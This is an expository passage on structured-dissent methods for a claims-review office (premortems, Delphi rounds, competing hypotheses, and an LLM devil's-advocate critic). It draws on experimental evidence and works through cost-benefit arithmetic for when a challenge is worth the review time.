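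A premortem can produce more reasons and lower confidence without improving decisions. In the head-start model, suppose it adds no evidence and only makes reviewers treat each recommendation as 85% likely to be right, when the true figure is 94%. With 3.6 minutes a claim, they would catch about 17 errors a day instead of ten, but false overrides would rise from about four to 17. The office would make around 36 wrong decisions a day instead of 30. That might still be worthwhile if missed errors did far more harm than false overrides, but a manager could get the same effect by telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

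A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, came closer to measuring quality. It assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at identifying serious risks that the people in the real case had missed.

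That is decent evidence that the method improves plans, but it may apply less well to a claim file, which may have only one fault, than to a torpedo project, which has many possible faults. People may also list problems without acting on them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that found an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail, including its complexity. Most teams proposed remedies, but few simplified the design.

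Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of American energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the technique. This is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment because the review counts risks that project teams identified at a site that had already adopted the method.

### Anonymous rounds and competing explanations

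Some objections never come up because people don't want their names attached to them. In a Delphi procedure, each member privately sends a coordinator a verdict with reasons. The coordinator removes the names, circulates the verdicts and reasons, and asks for new verdicts, usually for two or three rounds. The members don't have to meet, so reviewers can respond between other claims.

Anonymity alone would probably achieve little, because people who don't fear embarrassment can still assume that the majority knows best. Deutsch and Gerard's students often gave in to the majority even when they answered from behind partitions.

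The information the coordinator circulates may matter more. In the water-leak example, if the coordinator reported only the verdicts from the first round, the reviewers would see three votes for refusal and become surer of the wrong answer. If the coordinator also reported the reasons, each reviewer would learn what the other two had found. The form should therefore ask for a fact and a page number, and the coordinator should pass on facts that only one person mentioned instead of condensing them into a summary of the majority view.

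Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work, directs the disagreement at explanations instead of people. Reviewers list the possible explanations, mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and reject the explanations that the evidence contradicts. The water-leak claim might produce this table:

| Evidence | The pipe burst suddenly | The claimant ignored a slow leak |
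|---|---|---|
| The claimant reported it five weeks late | Fits, given the hospital letter | Fits |
| The photographs show old stains | Fits, given the survey of the earlier leak | Fits |
| The plumber's report dates the burst | Fits | Contradicts |

The first two rows were the aid's whole case for refusal, yet they fit both explanations. In the units of the head-start model, the weight of a piece of evidence $E$ is

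$$\ln\frac{P(E \mid \text{sudden burst})}{P(E \mid \text{slow leak})}$$

Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations has a weight of $\ln 1 = 0$, even if it looks bad for the claimant. The plumber's report could outweigh the aid's 94% record by itself only if it were about 16 times as likely after a sudden burst as after a slow leak.

The table can mislead if it omits the true explanation, such as water coming from a neighbour's flat, or if a reviewer who has already decided to refuse writes "fits" wherever that supports refusal. Even this small table needs six judgements, which at 30 seconds each would take a quarter of the time for a careful review. It is useful when two explanations could account for the same facts, but adds nothing when a single renewal notice settles the matter.

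### Using a language model as the critic

A language model can argue against a recommendation so that no group member has to risk their colleagues' disapproval by doing so. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024), using the reoffending task from their earlier experiment. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three.

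Participants first recorded a private prediction, then saw the prediction of an aid called RiskComp. They discussed each defendant in a text chat and voted again, and the majority decided. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes out of RiskComp's training data. It was right on 37.5% of the test cases involving those defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% of the defendants each group could expect to see.

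The critic used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. Its target was either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. In some groups it only posted three short questions at the start. In others it took part in the discussion. After each message, the software checked whether the participant was analysing the case and agreed with the critic's target. If so, the critic challenged their reasoning.

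| Critic | Groups | Clearest difference from groups without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, against the aid | 28 | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
| Opening questions only, against the aid | 28 | Followed the aid slightly more when it was right (p = 0.062) |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None |
| Opening questions only, against the majority | 23 | None |

Chiang and colleagues describe the accuracy gain from the interactive critic as more appropriate reliance on the aid. That is fair for the overall result, but no critic significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, which is what an office needs if it wants to catch more errors. The gain also appeared mainly for the kinds of defendant represented in RiskComp's training data, not for those where it was most often wrong.

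The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points of accuracy at most. The evidence for it is fairly weak. With four critics to compare against the control groups, roughly one experiment in five would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 even if no critic had any effect.

The experiment also does not establish that a critic should challenge the aid instead of the majority. The direct comparison of the two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), and only 17 groups had an interactive critic that opposed the majority. The researchers suggest that such a critic may argue unconvincingly or make people less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive critic challenged the majority than when it challenged the aid.

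In the chat logs, the critic usefully invited quiet members to speak and corrected a misunderstanding by pointing out that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile. But it also repeated itself and kept asking about information that nobody had. One participant wrote "Let the devil dance by its own" to suggest ignoring it.

People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 in groups where the critic only asked opening questions about the aid. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a critic. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable. If the office judged its procedures by asking staff how well a meeting had gone, it might drop the most accurate one.

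Newer experiments don't settle whether a better model would be a better critic. The language model in Córdova and colleagues' 2026 hiring experiment did more than object, so nobody can tell how much its objections contributed to the groups' success. A current model would probably repeat itself less than GPT-3.5 did, and an office could give it the whole file, but it would probably also be more persuasive when wrong.

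People may start deferring to an assigned critic instead of the automated aid. Two recent experiments make this risk plausible, although neither tested an assigned critic. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, teams often accepted inferior advice from a partly informed chatbot. In Tsuchiya and Baba's, a single dissenting AI drew participants away from both correct and incorrect majorities.

A critic that always opposes the aid does more damage as the aid improves. RiskComp was wrong on about 44% of the defendants, so the critic often argued for the right answer. In the claims office, it would argue for the wrong answer on 564 claims out of 600. To correct more errors than it caused, it would have to be nearly 16 times as likely to persuade reviewers when the aid was wrong as when it was right. On the 180 most doubtful claims, where 14% of recommendations are wrong, the required ratio falls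 to about six. If a missed error is also five times as bad as a false override, the required ratio is about 1.2.

The office should therefore use a critic only on doubtful or high-stakes claims. It could also ask the model for the strongest evidence on each side, with page numbers, instead of telling it to oppose the recommendation. Reviewers should know what instructions the model has. If it objects because someone told it to, the objection itself is not evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and reviewers should consider only the facts it cites.

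### What ten minutes of challenge costs

If five reviewers each spend ten minutes challenging a decision, they use 50 minutes of review time, enough for about four careful reviews. Among the most doubtful claims, 14% of recommendations are wrong. Assuming a careful review catches 80% of errors, spending that time on these claims would catch about 0.47 errors on average.

Let $g$ be the share of challenged claims on which the challenge turns a wrong decision into a right one, minus the share on which it does the opposite. Let $H$ be the harm of a mistake on the challenged claim, measured in ordinary missed errors. The challenge is worth its time if

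$$g \times H > \frac{50}{12} \times 0.14 \times 0.80 \approx 0.47$$

If organised disagreement brings a gain of seven percentage points, the most that the GPT-3.5 result suggests, a mistake would have to be about seven times as harmful as usual to justify it. A refusal that could make someone lose their home may be harmful enough, but a mistake on a £300 claim for a broken phone almost certainly isn't. The gain is likely to be larger where reviewers' private verdicts differ, because this shows that the file can support more than one answer.

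The method is most worthwhile for decisions that affect many claims. In the earlier example, the aid misread a new policy form and got 24 claims a day wrong. If a panel is deciding whether to accept that reading, a challenge with only a 2% chance of correcting it would prevent an expected 0.48 errors a day. The first day's benefit alone would justify the challenge, and the benefit would continue for as long as the office used the form.

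Most single claims justify a shorter version at most. After the provisional vote, each member of a three-person panel could silently write down one specific way the decision might be wrong and where in the file the proof would be. The panel would then check the suggestion easiest to verify. This takes two minutes, or six minutes of staff time, and fits into the 20-minute meeting described earlier if the panel cuts its discussion of the recommendation from six minutes to four.

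A reviewer can also run a premortem alone. Keysor and colleagues compared solo and group premortems among 43 students and found no significant difference in how much confidence fell. The sample was small and the researchers didn't compare the quality of decisions, but the result gives no reason to call a meeting just for a premortem. Even the solo version takes too long to use in every careful review, because it adds two minutes, as a staged reveal does.

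### How a challenge becomes a ritual

When an organisation requires a challenge at every meeting, the challenges soon become routine. The same person objects each week, perhaps the one who minds it least, and raises points that could apply to any claim, such as "Have we considered everything?" Colleagues wait politely for the objections to end. The panel is then recorded as having tested the decision, which makes a nominal review look more thorough than it was. Business Standard warns that devil's advocacy becomes "a mere formality" when the objector doesn't mean it.

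Rotating the role of objector helps a little, because no one becomes the person whose objections are ignored. Requiring objectors to cite a page number probably helps more, since they have to find something in the file under review. The chair should also let an objector say that they looked for a case against the decision and found none. If objectors must always object, they will invent weak objections, and their colleagues will learn to ignore the strong ones too.

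The office can record whether each challenge led anyone to check a page and whether the decision changed. If 40 full challenges change no decisions, the 95% interval for the share of challenges that change a decision runs from 0% to about 9%. At the assumed rates, reviewers could have used the 2,000 minutes those challenges took to check another 167 doubtful claims carefully and catch about 19 errors. The panel may have been right all 40 times, but the office should stop challenging claims of that kind unless the stakes were exceptionally high.

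Seeded errors could show whether a panel is effective or just a formality, but using them to measure a modest benefit would take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 80% to 90%, the office would need about 200 wrong recommendations reviewed with the challenge and 200 without. No panel could hear that many cases. Individual reviewers could work through them in about 80 hours at 12 minutes each, plus nearly seven hours for the two-minute challenges, so the office can realistically test only the solo version.
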